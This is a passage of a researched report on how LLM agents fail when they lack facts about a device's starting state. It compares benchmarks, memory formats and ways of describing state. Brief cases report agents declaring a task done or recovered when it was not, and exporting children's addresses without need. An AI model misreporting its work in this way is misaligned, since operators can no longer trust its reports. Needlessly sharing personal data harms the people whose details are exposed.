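These percentages come from an analysis of 156 runs that met some criteria but not all, and where the missing information was available. They describe how agents failed in those runs, not how often agents fail to check. Many other failures in the benchmark concern people's expectations rather than the current state. For example, agents exported a youth sports team's list with the children's home addresses, although the organizer didn't need them. In another scenario, agents turned off a background sound while the user read and never turned it back on.

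The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter do not separate failures caused by unchecked settings from those caused by unstated expectations. The scenarios were also designed to be hard. A language model drafted each one and revised it until the agent being tested failed or it reached the revision limit. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one other passed. The pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a phone assistant would fail in ordinary use.

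The results suggest that recognizing a missing fact when asked about it is a different skill from looking for one unprompted. Llama 4 Maverick almost always judged correctly in *ClosureBench* whether an unstated fact was false or unknown, but it passed only 18.0% of the phone scenarios. The two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

### Heavy objects and missing tools

Physical limits can make an action impossible even when the agent knows where everything is. In the benchmark by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundAct*, agents move through laboratories, offices and other places described in text. They have to explore to find objects and learn their properties. The tasks fall into seven categories, and three of them bear on the state most closely:

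- *Tool use*: to clean a table, the agent must first find and pick up a cloth, which makes the cleaning action available.
- *Implicit collaboration*: an object is too heavy for one agent, and the instruction doesn't mention that two are needed.
- *Attribute reasoning*: the instruction names a target by its properties, such as the heaviest box.

A run fails if the goal isn't met at the end. An impossible action only returns an error, so a run still counts as a success if the agent makes a wrong assumption and then recovers. The success rates therefore show less about agents' first assumptions than the formal-semantics study does.

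One task is to move a genome sequencer to a cold-storage vault. The sequencer weighs 100 kg, and the two available agents can carry 9 kg each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, controlling both agents, had them lift it together and finished in nine steps. One step was impossible because it sent both agents to the sequencer while one was still in another room, but the model corrected this after reading the error. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had one agent try to lift the sequencer alone. The error message gave the weight and the limit, but the model tried the same thing again on the next turn and soon afterwards declared the task done. A missing fact could therefore explain only the first attempt.

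The paper now covers 15 models, including some released in 2026. According to the abstract, agents succeed on 85–96% of tasks with fully specified instructions, but only 29–53% when the instruction leaves out a limiting fact. The lower range comes from a single category, in which agents have to combine tools, weight limits and teamwork in one plan. Strong models do far better when only one of these is involved. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 95.3% of direct commands, 89.9% of tool-use tasks and 91.0% of implicit collaboration tasks, but only 53.0% of the combined tasks. Much of the gap between the two ranges therefore comes from the difficulty of composing a longer plan.

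Of the four papers, only *GroundAct* reports a test that varies how much of the state the agent receives. Wang and colleagues gave some models the complete state at the start, including every object and its properties. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate rose from 56.4% to 84.0% on tool use but fell from 65.4% to 42.5% on implicit collaboration. DeepSeek-V3's success rate on implicit collaboration also fell, from 63.0% to 54.0%. According to the researchers, an agent with the full state doesn't have to search for tools, but it has more trouble picking out the one weight that matters among irrelevant properties.

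Of the results in these four papers, the 27.6-point gain comes closest to measuring the effect of missing facts. It doesn't measure how often agents make wrong assumptions, because an agent can also fail without assuming anything, for example by running out of steps while looking for a cloth it knows it needs. The paper is also unclear about how much is hidden in the two-agent tasks. It describes the model that controls both agents as having full view of the state, but the sample runs begin with exploration.

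*GroundAct*'s single-agent prompt instructs the model to always open a container before taking something out or putting something in, and lists forgetting this as a common cause of failure. An agent that follows the prompt will send the command to open a container without considering whether it is closed. Attribute reasoning also has little to do with hidden state. In one example, the task called for the heaviest black item, and Qwen2.5-7B picked a lighter silver one even though its input included the properties of all three candidates.

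### A laboratory with hidden faults

The setting closest to the vial and the heating device is a simulated biology laboratory in *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), a set of 11 types of physical task. An agent might have to load a clean pipette tip, draw up a set volume from a source container, dispense it into particular wells on a plate, shake or incubate the plate and measure the result. The starting volumes, supply of tips, orientation of the plate and condition of the equipment vary from run to run. The simulator also introduces faults, such as a blocked camera view, missing supplies or an action that only partly works. It hides the contents of the containers and the schedule of faults, so the agent has to learn about them from camera images, the devices' screens and its measurements.

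This is a much harder version of the lid problem, since a well may hold less liquid than the plan requires even if every earlier command seemed to succeed. But the design limits how often an agent can act without knowing the state. Before each operation, the harness checks the volumes, the condition of the pipette tip, the order of device operations and whether the agent's last observation is recent enough. These checks push the agent to look, whereas in the formal-semantics study the agent decided for itself when to do so.

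The score is a weighted average of six parts:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| The right liquids end up in the right places | 30% |
| The agent verifies the state from camera images | 20% |
| It recovers from faults | 15% |
| It uses few actions and supplies | 15% |
| It follows the safety rules | 10% |
| It turns its decisions into correct device commands | 10% |

Five models from 2026 (three versions of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5) scored between 59.0% and 85.2%, depending on the model and the harness. An agent with full marks everywhere else and none for verifying the state would score 80%, so that score doesn't mean the agent completed 80% of the experiments. Dai and colleagues don't separately report errors caused by an unknown starting condition, and the score combines them with poor vision, slow recovery and bad planning.

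Perception is a serious problem across the benchmark. In a LEGO-building task, a pair of bricks drifted by about 21 mm, but GPT-6 Astra treated this as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. In another run, Claude Opus 5 declared that it had recovered from a slip when the supporting bricks were still 66 to 73 mm out of place. Both agents received new images after every physical action but misjudged what had changed, and checking more often doesn't help an agent that misreads the images.

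### Do newer models do better?

Three of the four benchmarks allow some comparison between older and newer models from the same company. The fourth, the formal-semantics study, tested no later generation. Its researchers chose models not trained for long reasoning and note that models with such training may behave differently. The 7.3% checking rate therefore describes models about two years old and may not hold for current ones.

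| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone scenarios passed | GPT-4.1: 18.5% | GPT-5: 44.9% |
| Phone scenarios passed | GPT-5: 44.9% | GPT-5.2: 33.7% |
| *GroundAct*, tool use | Qwen2.5-72B: 56.4% | Qwen3.6-Plus: 85.2% |
| *GroundAct*, implicit collaboration | Qwen2.5-72B: 65.4% | Qwen3.6-Plus: 86.5% |
| *GroundAct*, attribute reasoning | Qwen2.5-72B: 57.4% | Qwen3.6-Plus: 52.1% |
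| Biology laboratory score, Codex harness | GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 73.8% |
| Biology laboratory score, Pi harness | GPT-5.6 Sol: 81.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 59.0% |

The clearest gains are in finding tools and in noticing that an object is too heavy for one agent. Among smaller models, size matters a great deal. Within the Qwen2.5 family, success on tool use rises from 1.8% with 3 billion parameters to 15.4% with 7 billion and 56.4% with 72 billion. Some of this increase reflects basic competence, since the smallest model completed only 0.6% of direct commands, which involve no hidden obstacle.

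Among stronger models, progress is uneven. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the phone scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2-pro passed 48.3%, which is too close to GPT-5's rate to be a clear improvement. More thinking before each action added only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and nothing for the other models tested this way. The researchers chose the scenarios partly by how GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 performed, which complicates the comparison. On *GroundAct*'s attribute reasoning, GPT-4o scored 77.8% and beat every newer model in the paper, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.7%.

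Agents fail less as models become more capable, though not steadily, and these scores don't show whether the closed-lid failure is declining at the same pace. A newer model may check the state before acting more often, or it may assume just as much about the start but recover better from errors or write better long plans. Counting how often each model checks a relevant fact before its first action, on the same tasks, would be a more direct test.

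The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.0% in the biology laboratory with one harness and 85.2% with another. In the benchmark's smart-home task, where agents must look up the state of rooms and devices before changing them, Claude Opus 5 scored 93.6% with Claude Code and 45.1% with Factory Droid. Dai and colleagues evaluated only 10 to 30 cases for each combination, so small differences are unreliable, but a gap of almost 50 points for the same model is unlikely to be due to chance.

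## What changes when the initial state is written into memory?

A language model chooses its next call from the text in its input, so adding a fact to that text can change the call without any change to the model or the tools. Suppose the heating device starts with its lid closed and its vial outside. A harness could give the model this input, constructed for illustration:

```
Task: heat the vial.
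Tools: open_lid, load_vial, close_lid, heat
Rules: load_vial needs an open lid and the vial outside.
       heat needs a closed lid and the vial inside.
State: vial: out
```

Or it could give the model the same input with one more entry in the last line:

```
State: vial: out; lid: closed
```

The two inputs could lead to these calls:

| | Lid's position missing | "lid: closed" included |
|---|---|---|
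| First call | `load_vial()` | `open_lid()` |
| Second call | `close_lid()` | `load_vial()` |
| Third call | `heat()` | `close_lid()` |
| Fourth call | none | `heat()` |
| Result | vial outside and cold | vial inside and heated |

Neither sequence is certain. A model might open the lid as a precaution without being told its position, or it might ignore the extra entry. But the entry reduces the two possible starting states to one, so the model no longer has to guess.

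Opening the lid as a precaution would not work if the device had a single `toggle_lid()` instead of `open_lid()` and `close_lid()`, and ended the run after any impossible call. The agent would need to know the lid's starting position, as with the lamp switch described by Lobo and colleagues.

In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate the minimum an agent needs to remember. They group two histories together if the correct responses from then on are always the same. To guarantee success when there are N groups, the agent needs access to at least log₂ N bits of information about the past. The toggling device has two groups, lid open and lid closed, so the agent needs at least log₂ 2 = 1 bit. On the original device, the same four calls work for both histories, so an agent that only has to heat the vial needs no information about the lid. Even when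 an agent has the information it needs, it can fail to use it.

The harness also needs a source for the initial state. *JARVIS* (2026) describes a Claude Opus 5.5 agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the agent keeps written records for each machine and reads them before acting on it. The records include earlier failures, each with its symptom, cause and fix. When a new machine arrives, the agent fills in its records from the manuals. It may not move the machine until it has recorded the emergency stop, the limits and a safe pose, none of which it may assume. A manual can supply these lasting facts but not the current position of a lid, which has to come from a sensor, a person or a reliable record from the previous session.

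Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemCompiler* that memories inserted once at the start of a task soon stop matching the agent's situation, and can make weaker models perform worse than they would with no memory. Their system instead uses a short description of the agent's current state to select and rewrite the relevant memories. Across three sets of simulated tasks, including ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it improved on agents without memory by up to 129%. Because the state description helps to choose other memories, this gain doesn't measure the value of stating a missing initial fact.

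### A finite-state record of an instrument

SciBORG, the system by Muhoberac and colleagues, keeps track of state with a *finite-state automaton*. An automaton of this kind consists of a fixed set of states and the events that move a system from one to another. For the invented heating device, it could look like this, with a dash for an impossible call:

| Current state | `open_lid()` | `load_vial()` | `close_lid()` | `heat()` |
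|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed, vial out | open, vial out | – | no change | – |
| open, vial out | no change | open, vial in | closed, vial out | – |
| open, vial in | no change | – | closed, vial in | – |
| closed, vial in | open, vial in | – | no change | vial heated |

A harness with this table can look up the next state after each successful call and add it to the model's input, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the state from a long log. But the harness still needs a starting state. If a developer sets it to "open, vial out" by default, the unsupported assumption moves from the model to the harness.

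SciBORG builds its agents from source code documentation and adds the automaton as memory. Muhoberac and colleagues connected the agents to physical and virtual equipment, including microwave synthesizers that run user-specified reactions. They also had several agents work together to retrieve test results from PubChem, a public chemistry database. They report that the memory preserves context over long workflows and lets agents recover when a tool fails. They conclude that "memory and state awareness are critical enablers" of planning and reliability, but this conclusion doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the initial state from the benefits of remembering past actions and recovering from errors.

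How much a state record appears to help also depends on how the agent is scored. Purdue Research Foundation's *Scientific Bespoke Artificial Intelligence Agents Optimized for Research Goals*, a page offering SciBORG for licensing, lists three scoring methods. Output-based scoring measures only whether the agent produced the desired result. State-based scoring checks whether the system moved from its initial state to the desired final state, by any route. Path-based scoring examines the actions, their order and their inputs.

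Consider three runs on the heating device, all starting with the lid closed and ending with a message that the vial is hot. If the message is the desired output, the scores are:

| Run | Output | Final state | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens, loads, closes, heats | pass | pass | pass |
| Tries to load, gets an error, then opens, loads, closes, heats | pass | pass | fail |
| Tries to load, closes, heats an empty chamber | pass | fail | fail |

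Path-based scoring is the only one of the three that detects the wrong first call in the second run. If memory made every run like the second go like the first, the agent would stop making this mistake, but state-based scores would not change. However, an agent that sensibly inspects the lid first also departs from the expected path, so a path-based scorer has to accept more than one path.

### Restoring a missing result

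Mehrotra and colleagues ran a controlled test of what happens when an agent gets back information it lacks. Their software, LACUNA, generates tasks with known answers. In one 64-step task, the model receives a four-digit number to store on each odd-numbered step and a request for a recently stored number, identified by its label, on each even-numbered step. The harness clears the model's input at every step and supplies only the four latest results. Once the task is under way, each request can be for any of four stored numbers, two of which are no longer in the input.

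When a question concerned one of these missing numbers, the researchers tried three versions of the prompt:

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy on the affected steps |
|---|---|
| The missing number | 100% |
| A different number of the same length, from the same task | 0% |
| Nothing | 11.3% |

The test covered GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, with three generated tasks for each version of the prompt. All four models scored 100% with the correct number and 0% with the wrong one.

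The equal-length wrong number is a control for the added text. Adding the missing number also makes the prompt longer, and the extra text might change the model's answer whatever it contains. The wrong number didn't help, so the benefit must have come from the correct content.

The control number that Mehrotra and colleagues call irrelevant differed from the restored number only in being incorrect, according to their appendix, so it was close to a false memory. Accuracy was lower with it than with nothing added, probably because the models relied on the number they received.

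The paper attributes the 11.3% to lucky guesses, but that is surprisingly high, since a random four-digit guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. A likely explanation is that the four latest results include answers to earlier questions, which repeat stored numbers, so a model that copied a number from its input would sometimes pick the right one.

The experiment is encouraging but limited evidence for the closed-lid case. The restored items were earlier results in an artificial task, not physical facts. The missing number was itself the answer, so the model only had to copy it. An agent given "Lid: closed" still has to combine that fact with the rule about loading and put the calls in the right order. The question also named the number the model needed, whereas an instruction to heat a vial doesn't mention that the lid matters.

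In a second task, the model had to use the restored information in a calculation. Each answer was a maximum that depended on two earlier results. Over whole runs, three models averaged 64.2% with nothing added, 71.4% with wrong numbers and 100% with the correct ones. Wrong numbers did less harm here because a number too small to be the maximum doesn't affect the answer. Similarly, a wrong entry for the lid doesn't matter until a call depends on the lid.

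A third task showed how one missing result can spoil later steps. Each answer was a sum that included two earlier answers. When the harness kept only half of the results the model might need, accuracy was 16.1%. It would have been about 36% if each missing result had affected only its own step. In one run with a larger memory, the model made 19 errors on steps with missing inputs and 26 more by correctly adding numbers that were already wrong. The heating device has a similar dependence, since `heat()` can't work if an earlier `load_vial()` failed.

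### Named entries or free text

A memory with enough room can still fail if the harness deletes the wrong entry. In the summing task, Mehrotra and colleagues tested a memory that could hold all 16 results the model might need. The score was 93.4% when the harness kept the 16 latest results, but 41.0% when it deleted whichever result had gone unused the longest. Restoring the deleted results brought the score back to 93.4%, while adding irrelevant numbers instead raised it only to 44.4%.

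Deleting the least recently used entry could be a bad policy for initial facts. A harness might record "lid: closed" in the morning, and the agent might not use that entry until it has prepared several samples. By then, the entry would be among the first to be deleted.

The format of the memory also made a difference. The researchers compared storage as labelled entries, known as *key-value* storage, with a page of free text. For the heating device, a key-value entry might be `lid: closed`, while free text might mention the lid somewhere in a paragraph of notes. Both versions deleted the least recently used information first. On the task of storing and recalling numbers, the labelled entries gave higher accuracy for every model:

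| Model | Advantage of labelled entries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 33.0 points |

Labels probably suit this task especially well because every question asks for a number by its label. The researchers also could not guarantee that the free text contained the same amount of information as the labelled entries.

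Free text can do better than labelled entries when the model decides what to keep in its notes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.2% this way, compared with 66.4% for labelled entries under the fixed deletion rule. GPT-5.6 improved by a similar amount, from 65.0% to 75.0%, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 61.6% to 43.8%. On the task of finding maxima, both kinds of memory scored about 22%, far below the 65.4% for a harness that kept recent results and allowed no retrieval.

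Scores for existing memory software varied just as much. On the storing and recalling task, agents using Graphiti scored 100%, those using Mem0 scored 99.6%, and those using Letta scored 37.0%. Mehrotra and colleagues caution that these systems ran under different storage conditions, so the scores are not a ranking of products. The scores do show that an agent with an external memory can still fail to retrieve or use what it needs.

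### Teaching a laboratory robot the order of steps

In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) tested memory on a task much more like the one with the vial and the heating device. At Argonne National Laboratory, they had agents write code for a robotic arm that makes thin polymer films. The arm has a finger gripper for vials and a vacuum gripper for substrates, the small plates that carry the film. The agents received basic commands and the layout of the racks, but not the laboratory's ready-made routines.

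The hardest task had 25 steps. The agents had to find the coating conditions in a scientific paper, place a substrate on the coating station and move a vial of polymer to a clamp. Then they had to close the clamp, uncap the vial, transfer some of the liquid to the substrate and coat it. If nothing holds the vial when the robot tries to uncap it, the process fails.

The researchers scored each program in two ways. *Code correctness* is based mainly on how many of the 25 steps the program contains, and *code execution* on how many it completes before a mistake stops it. They ran each model four times without human feedback and four times with stored human corrections:

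| Model | Correctness without corrections | Execution without corrections | Correctness with corrections | Execution with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 24% | 84% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 24–36% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 | 64–80% | 16–60% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 64–80% | 100% | 100% |

The o3 model listed all 25 steps in every run, but three of its four programs failed after step 16 because the vial was not held when the robot tried to uncap it. The fourth completed 20 steps. One of Claude 3.5's programs failed at the uncapping step for the same reason. With corrections stored in memory, all four o3 runs reached 100%.

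In these failures, as with the closed lid, a precondition doesn't hold when the robot acts, but the cause is different. The agent's own program was supposed to secure the vial before uncapping it, so the agent needed to order its actions to keep the vial in place, rather than be told that someone had left a clamp open.

The stored memories addressed that problem. When a person gives advice, a background agent decides whether to keep it, rewrites it as a general question and answer, and saves it. Later, the software searches for memories similar to the new task. Vriza and colleagues show two memories about moving a substrate. One describes how to pick it up, carry it to the coating station and switch on the station's vacuum. The other adds that the gripper should then switch off its own vacuum to release the substrate. Both describe a procedure and don't record the current state of the laboratory.

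The first memory nevertheless contains an assumption about the initial state. Its code sends the gripper to the top-left slot of the substrate rack, which works if the slot holds a fresh substrate, as it does in the layout given to the agents. If someone has emptied the slot before a later run, the same code will still send the gripper there. A stored procedure can therefore bring back an assumption that was correct when someone taught the procedure but is no longer true.

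The improvement on the 25-step task is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Each condition had only four trials. Three used exactly the same prompt, the fourth used a reworded version, and the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so many of the runs were near-copies of each other. The models are also old, and a newer one might order the steps correctly without help. The experiment also lacks the control that makes the LACUNA result convincing, which is a condition with equally long but unhelpful memories.

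A second experiment, on an X-ray instrument, shows the limits of procedural memory more clearly. The agent had to compare two images, find an isolated particle that appeared bright, and move the beam there. Without corrections, GPT-4o mini chose both the wrong location and the wrong command in all four runs. With corrections, it chose the right command every time but still the wrong location. GPT-4o benefited more, finding the correct location in two of four runs with corrections and in none without them. Vriza and colleagues conclude that human feedback helped with commands but did little to improve the models' ability to read images. Likewise, an agent that learns "open the lid before loading" still has to find out whether the lid is closed.

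### An experiment that separates the state from the rule

To measure the effect of a state description, an experiment would have to vary it separately from the rule. The heating device needs four versions of the input:

| | Rule withheld | Rule given |
|---|---|---|
| **State withheld** | No mention of the lid | "Loading needs an open lid" |
| **State given** | "The lid is closed" | "The lid is closed. Loading needs an open lid" |

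Let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent makes the right first call, with one subscript for what the input contains. The effect of the state description is then

p(both) − p(rule only)

when the agent has the rule, and

p(state only) − p(neither)

when it doesn't. If models already know that a closed lid blocks loading, the two differences should be similar. On an unfamiliar device, whose rules a model can't guess, the first difference should be much larger, because the state is of little use without the rule.

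The lid should start open in half of the runs, with the description changed to match. Otherwise, an agent that always opens the lid would score perfectly without using the description. Inputs that omit the state should instead contain an unrelated sentence of the same length, such as one about the room's lighting. The harness should provide the description only once, before the first call, so that it doesn't also remind the agent of its own actions.

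A fifth version would give the rule and a false state, such as "the lid is open" when it is closed. An agent that relies on this description should do worse than one with no description. Comparing the two would show how much an error in memory hurts performance, including when a correct description has gone out of date.

The experiment would need many runs. Even with 400 runs in each of the four main versions and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two state effects would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Four runs per condition, as in the Argonne study, could detect only very large effects.

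Existing studies cover parts of this design:

| Study | What it varied | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | State and rules together, either in the prompt or available through tools | The effect of either one alone |
| Wang and colleagues | Complete or partial knowledge of the state | The effect of the rule, and of a false state |
| Vriza and colleagues | Stored corrections to the procedure, with the rack layout always given | The effect of the initial state |
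| Mehrotra and colleagues | A correct, wrong or missing earlier result | Physical facts and the preconditions of tools |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | Correct, random or no coordinates while training on Sokoban | Facts that the agent can't already see |

The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the state description in physical tasks. Complete descriptions helped Qwen2.5-72B find tools but made it worse at noticing objects that were too heavy, which the researchers attributed to the many irrelevant properties listed. A single line about the lid might help without distracting the model in the same way. None of the five studies tested that line both with and without the rule.

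## What should a description of the initial state contain?

A description of the initial state needs to contain only the facts that affect what the agent should do, and most of these can be identified from the plan. A complete description of even a small heating device would never end, because it could cover the lid, the vial, the chamber's temperature, the color of the casing, the age of the hinge and so on.

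Call a tool call *correct* in a state if it is possible there and the agent can still reach its goal afterwards, and let C(*s*) be the set of correct next calls in state *s*. A fact belongs in the description if there are two possible states, *s* and *s′*, that differ only in that fact and for which C(*s*) ≠ C(*s′*). In other words, it belongs if a different value would change what the agent can correctly do next. For the device with four tools and the task of heating a vial, the test gives these results:

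| Fact | What depends on it | Include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lid | With the vial outside, `load_vial()` is correct if the lid is open and impossible if it is closed | Yes |
| Vial | With the lid closed, `heat()` is correct only if the vial is inside | Yes |
| Temperature | Nothing, under the device's four rules | No |
| Color | Nothing | No |

The last two answers could change with the rules or the task. If the manual forbids loading a chamber hotter than 50 °C, the agent has to wait for a hot chamber to cool, so the temperature belongs in the description. The color would matter if there were two devices on the bench and the researcher asked for the white one. The test also applies to every step of the plan. If a fact affects only the third call, the agent still needs to know it before making that call.

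An agent can sometimes do without a fact that passes the test. On this device, it doesn't need to know the lid's position if it always opens the lid first, though that fails on the version with `toggle_lid()`.

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, list four criteria for a good state representation, taken from research on reinforcement learning. It should contain enough information to choose an action, contain enough to judge how promising the situation is, carry over to similar situations, and stay small. The relevance test mainly helps meet the first and last criteria. Wong and colleagues add that the only way to find out whether a format meets the criteria is to measure how well an agent performs with it.

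### Standing knowledge and present facts

*Standing knowledge* about how a device works, such as "loading needs an open lid", will still be true tomorrow, but a *present fact* about its current state, such as "the lid is closed", may not be. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* (2026), which describes a specification for agents that operate physical devices, separates the two. Each device's driver produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what can be adjusted and which safety limits apply. The agent gets current values by sending "read" commands such as "get temperature".

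An agent can have excellent standing knowledge and still lack the fact it needs. In *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an agent to maintain a quantum computer that stores information in single rubidium atoms held by laser light. Over 90 days, the agent carried out more than 850 calibrations, checks and similar tasks. Its standing knowledge was in documents called Skills, which the researchers distilled from experts' knowledge.

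One Skill gives the expected frequency of each laser. In one reported case, the agent read the frequencies of six lasers twice, seven seconds apart. Five were within 10 MHz of their expected values both times. The sixth, a cooling laser, was 107 MHz too low in the first reading and 565 MHz too low in the second. Someone was adjusting this laser by hand, and nothing was broken. The agent could not tell this from the readings alone, and it had no record of what anyone had done to the laser in the preceding minutes.

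Guo and colleagues propose this case as a test for laboratory agents. An agent passes if it stops and asks whether someone adjusted the laser, and fails if it reports a fault, concludes that the laser is settling, or starts an experiment. Their agent took the second reading without being told to, could not determine the cause, and asked. They write that the Skill already covered the instrument, so the agent lacked "knowledge of the present state of the laboratory".

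Recent changes made by hand belong among the present facts, because a note that someone was adjusting the cooling laser would have answered the question. Settings that people can change between tasks belong there too, even if they rarely change them. These settings can be mistaken for standing knowledge. The Skill stored the laser's expected frequency that way, but the laboratory could adjust it, and the laser had settled at the second value on other occasions.

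A second task from the same laboratory shows the opposite gap, in which the agent has all the facts about the current state but no explanation of what they mean. The agent had to prepare a scan using a settings file that contained leftovers from earlier work. The file listed several durations for a laser pulse where the scan needed one, which would have silently added a second dimension to the scan. It also contained the previous experiment's readout mode and a constant that belonged elsewhere. When the Skill did not explain the parameters, the agent took several minutes and repeatedly stopped to ask which ones to change. When the Skill explained them, the agent identified the ones to change without asking. Guo and colleagues don't give success rates for either task, so these cases don't show how common the two gaps are.

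### Unknown values, sources and times

A description that omits the lid is as ambiguous as a request that omits it. With an entry of "lid: unknown", the agent can see that the lid matters and that nobody has established whether it is open. If the format allows only "open" and "closed", someone who hasn't looked has to guess, and the agent can't distinguish that guess from an observation.

OPC UA, the OPC Foundation's standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment, similarly requires each reading to have a status code as well as a value. If the status indicates an error, the server replaces the value with null so that old or meaningless numbers aren't mistaken for measurements.

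Each entry also needs a source. The entry "lid: closed" could come from a sensor, from a person who saw the lid, or from the harness, which may have inferred the lid's position because `close_lid()` ran earlier. That inference is wrong if the lid jammed. If the source is included, an agent can decide how much to trust the entry, and a person investigating a failure can trace the mistake.

The time matters because facts change at different speeds. The cooling laser's frequency moved by 458 MHz in seven seconds, while a vial on a bench may stay there all day. The time should be when someone or something observed the fact. If a harness stamped every entry with the time it assembled the prompt, an hour-old reading would look new. The OPC Foundation's *DataValue* rules guard against this by requiring a server that receives a value from another server to pass on the source time unchanged.

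For the heating device, with the added rule about loading a hot chamber, a description could look like this:

```
Present state (compiled 09:15:00)
lid: closed              source: lid sensor      time: 09:14:58
vial: outside            source: bench camera    time: 09:14:40
temperature: unknown     source: sensor error    time: 09:14:58
changes by hand: none reported    source: operator   time: 08:50:00
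other problems: none reported     source: operator   time: 08:50:00
```

This block omits the rules about loading and heating because they are standing knowledge and belong in the tool definitions. It omits the color because the color failed the relevance test. It includes the temperature, even though the value is unknown, because loading might be forbidden at the current temperature. The operator's two entries are 25 minutes old, so they are weaker evidence of the present state than the lid sensor's reading.

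### Sentences or data structures

The same facts could also go into a sentence: "The lid is closed and the vial is outside, but the temperature sensor isn't working." Wong and colleagues tested whether the format matters by using the same models and tasks and changing only how the prompt expressed the current state.

One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves three disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The first format was a sentence listing the disks on each peg. The second was a dictionary, `"A": [2,1,0], "B": [], "C": []`. The third was a matrix, a grid of numbers in which −1 marked an empty place. The score is the average share of disks on the goal peg at the end. These are the results for five of the seven models:

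| Model | Sentences | Dictionary | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Phi4-14B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Across all seven models, every statistically significant change from using the dictionary instead of the sentences was a decline. DeepSeek-R1-14B improved with the dictionary, but not significantly. Some models read −1 as a disk, and others tried to move disks from empty pegs. The dictionary did help in some successful runs, where the model used the empty brackets to rule out impossible moves.

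In the second task, an agent had to collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. Replacing the sentences with symbols lowered DeepSeek-R1-14B's score from 0.58 to 0.39, because models lost track of which object was the enemy and which was the goal. Adding the agent's position to the sentences raised DeepSeek-R1-14B's score from 0.58 to 0.75 but lowered the score of LLaVA-Phi3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, from 0.43 to 0.23.

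These results favor ordinary words over codes, so "lid: closed" is safer than "L=0". They are weaker evidence against labels, because a mixed format of tagged lists halved one model's score in the puzzle but made no significant difference for the other six. Labelled entries also did much better than free text in the storage experiments by Mehrotra and colleagues, although there the model had to retrieve a number by its label. Wong and colleagues tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Current agents routinely receive tool definitions as structured data and may read dictionaries more reliably.

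Who writes the description can matter as much as its format. In another test on the puzzle, the agent received either the full history, its own summary, or the correct current state from the simulator. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the correct state. Llama3.1-8B also did best with the correct state, but LLaVA-Phi3 fell from 0.20 with the full history to zero with the correct state.

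### When a more accurate description doesn't help

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a similar effect with a robot. Their Lockbox is a wooden panel with four moving parts, each with two possible positions. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has to discover these dependencies by trying moves. OpenAI's o1 chose which part the robot arm should move next and had up to 20 moves to free the target part.

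o1 had ten trials with each of three inputs: color photographs, photographs with depth information, and an exact list of the parts' positions. With each input, it solved the puzzle in eight of the ten trials. It reached eight successes within 11 moves with photographs and within 15 with the exact list, even though it misjudged the result of a move 21.7% of the time with photographs and only 4.9% with the list. A simple strategy modelled on human problem solving, given the same list, solved every trial, and 80% of them within 9 moves. The list therefore contained enough information, but o1 used it poorly. The difference between 11 and 15 moves is uncertain, because each number depends on when the eighth success came in a set of only ten trials.

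To test whether errors could help, Zenkri and Brock ran a text simulation with GPT-4o. They reversed the reported outcome of each move with a fixed probability, so a part that had moved might be reported as not having moved. They ran 30 trials at each probability. The success rate was 23.3% when all reports were correct and peaked at about 2.85 times that, or roughly 66%, when 40% were false. Reports with that many errors are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, so the agent can't have succeeded more often by learning more from them.

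False reports probably raised the success rate by breaking up repetition. With correct reports, the agent repeated a sequence of three or more moves in about 80% of trials. That share was about a quarter lower when 40% of the reports were false. A failed move leaves the parts where they were, so the agent sees the same state again and may make the same choice. Zenkri and Brock consider this a possible explanation. They don't interpret the higher success rate as better reasoning, and they note that the models they used, all from OpenAI, are no longer the state of the art.

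The study doesn't justify making descriptions vague. It varied the description's accuracy and format rather than its length, and the hard part of the puzzle was finding the rules, which none of the inputs stated. Likewise, an agent that doesn't know a closed lid blocks loading could read "lid: closed" and keep calling `load_vial()`. In *GroundAct*, complete state descriptions lowered some models' scores on one type of task, which is better evidence that saying more can hurt.

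### Who fills it in

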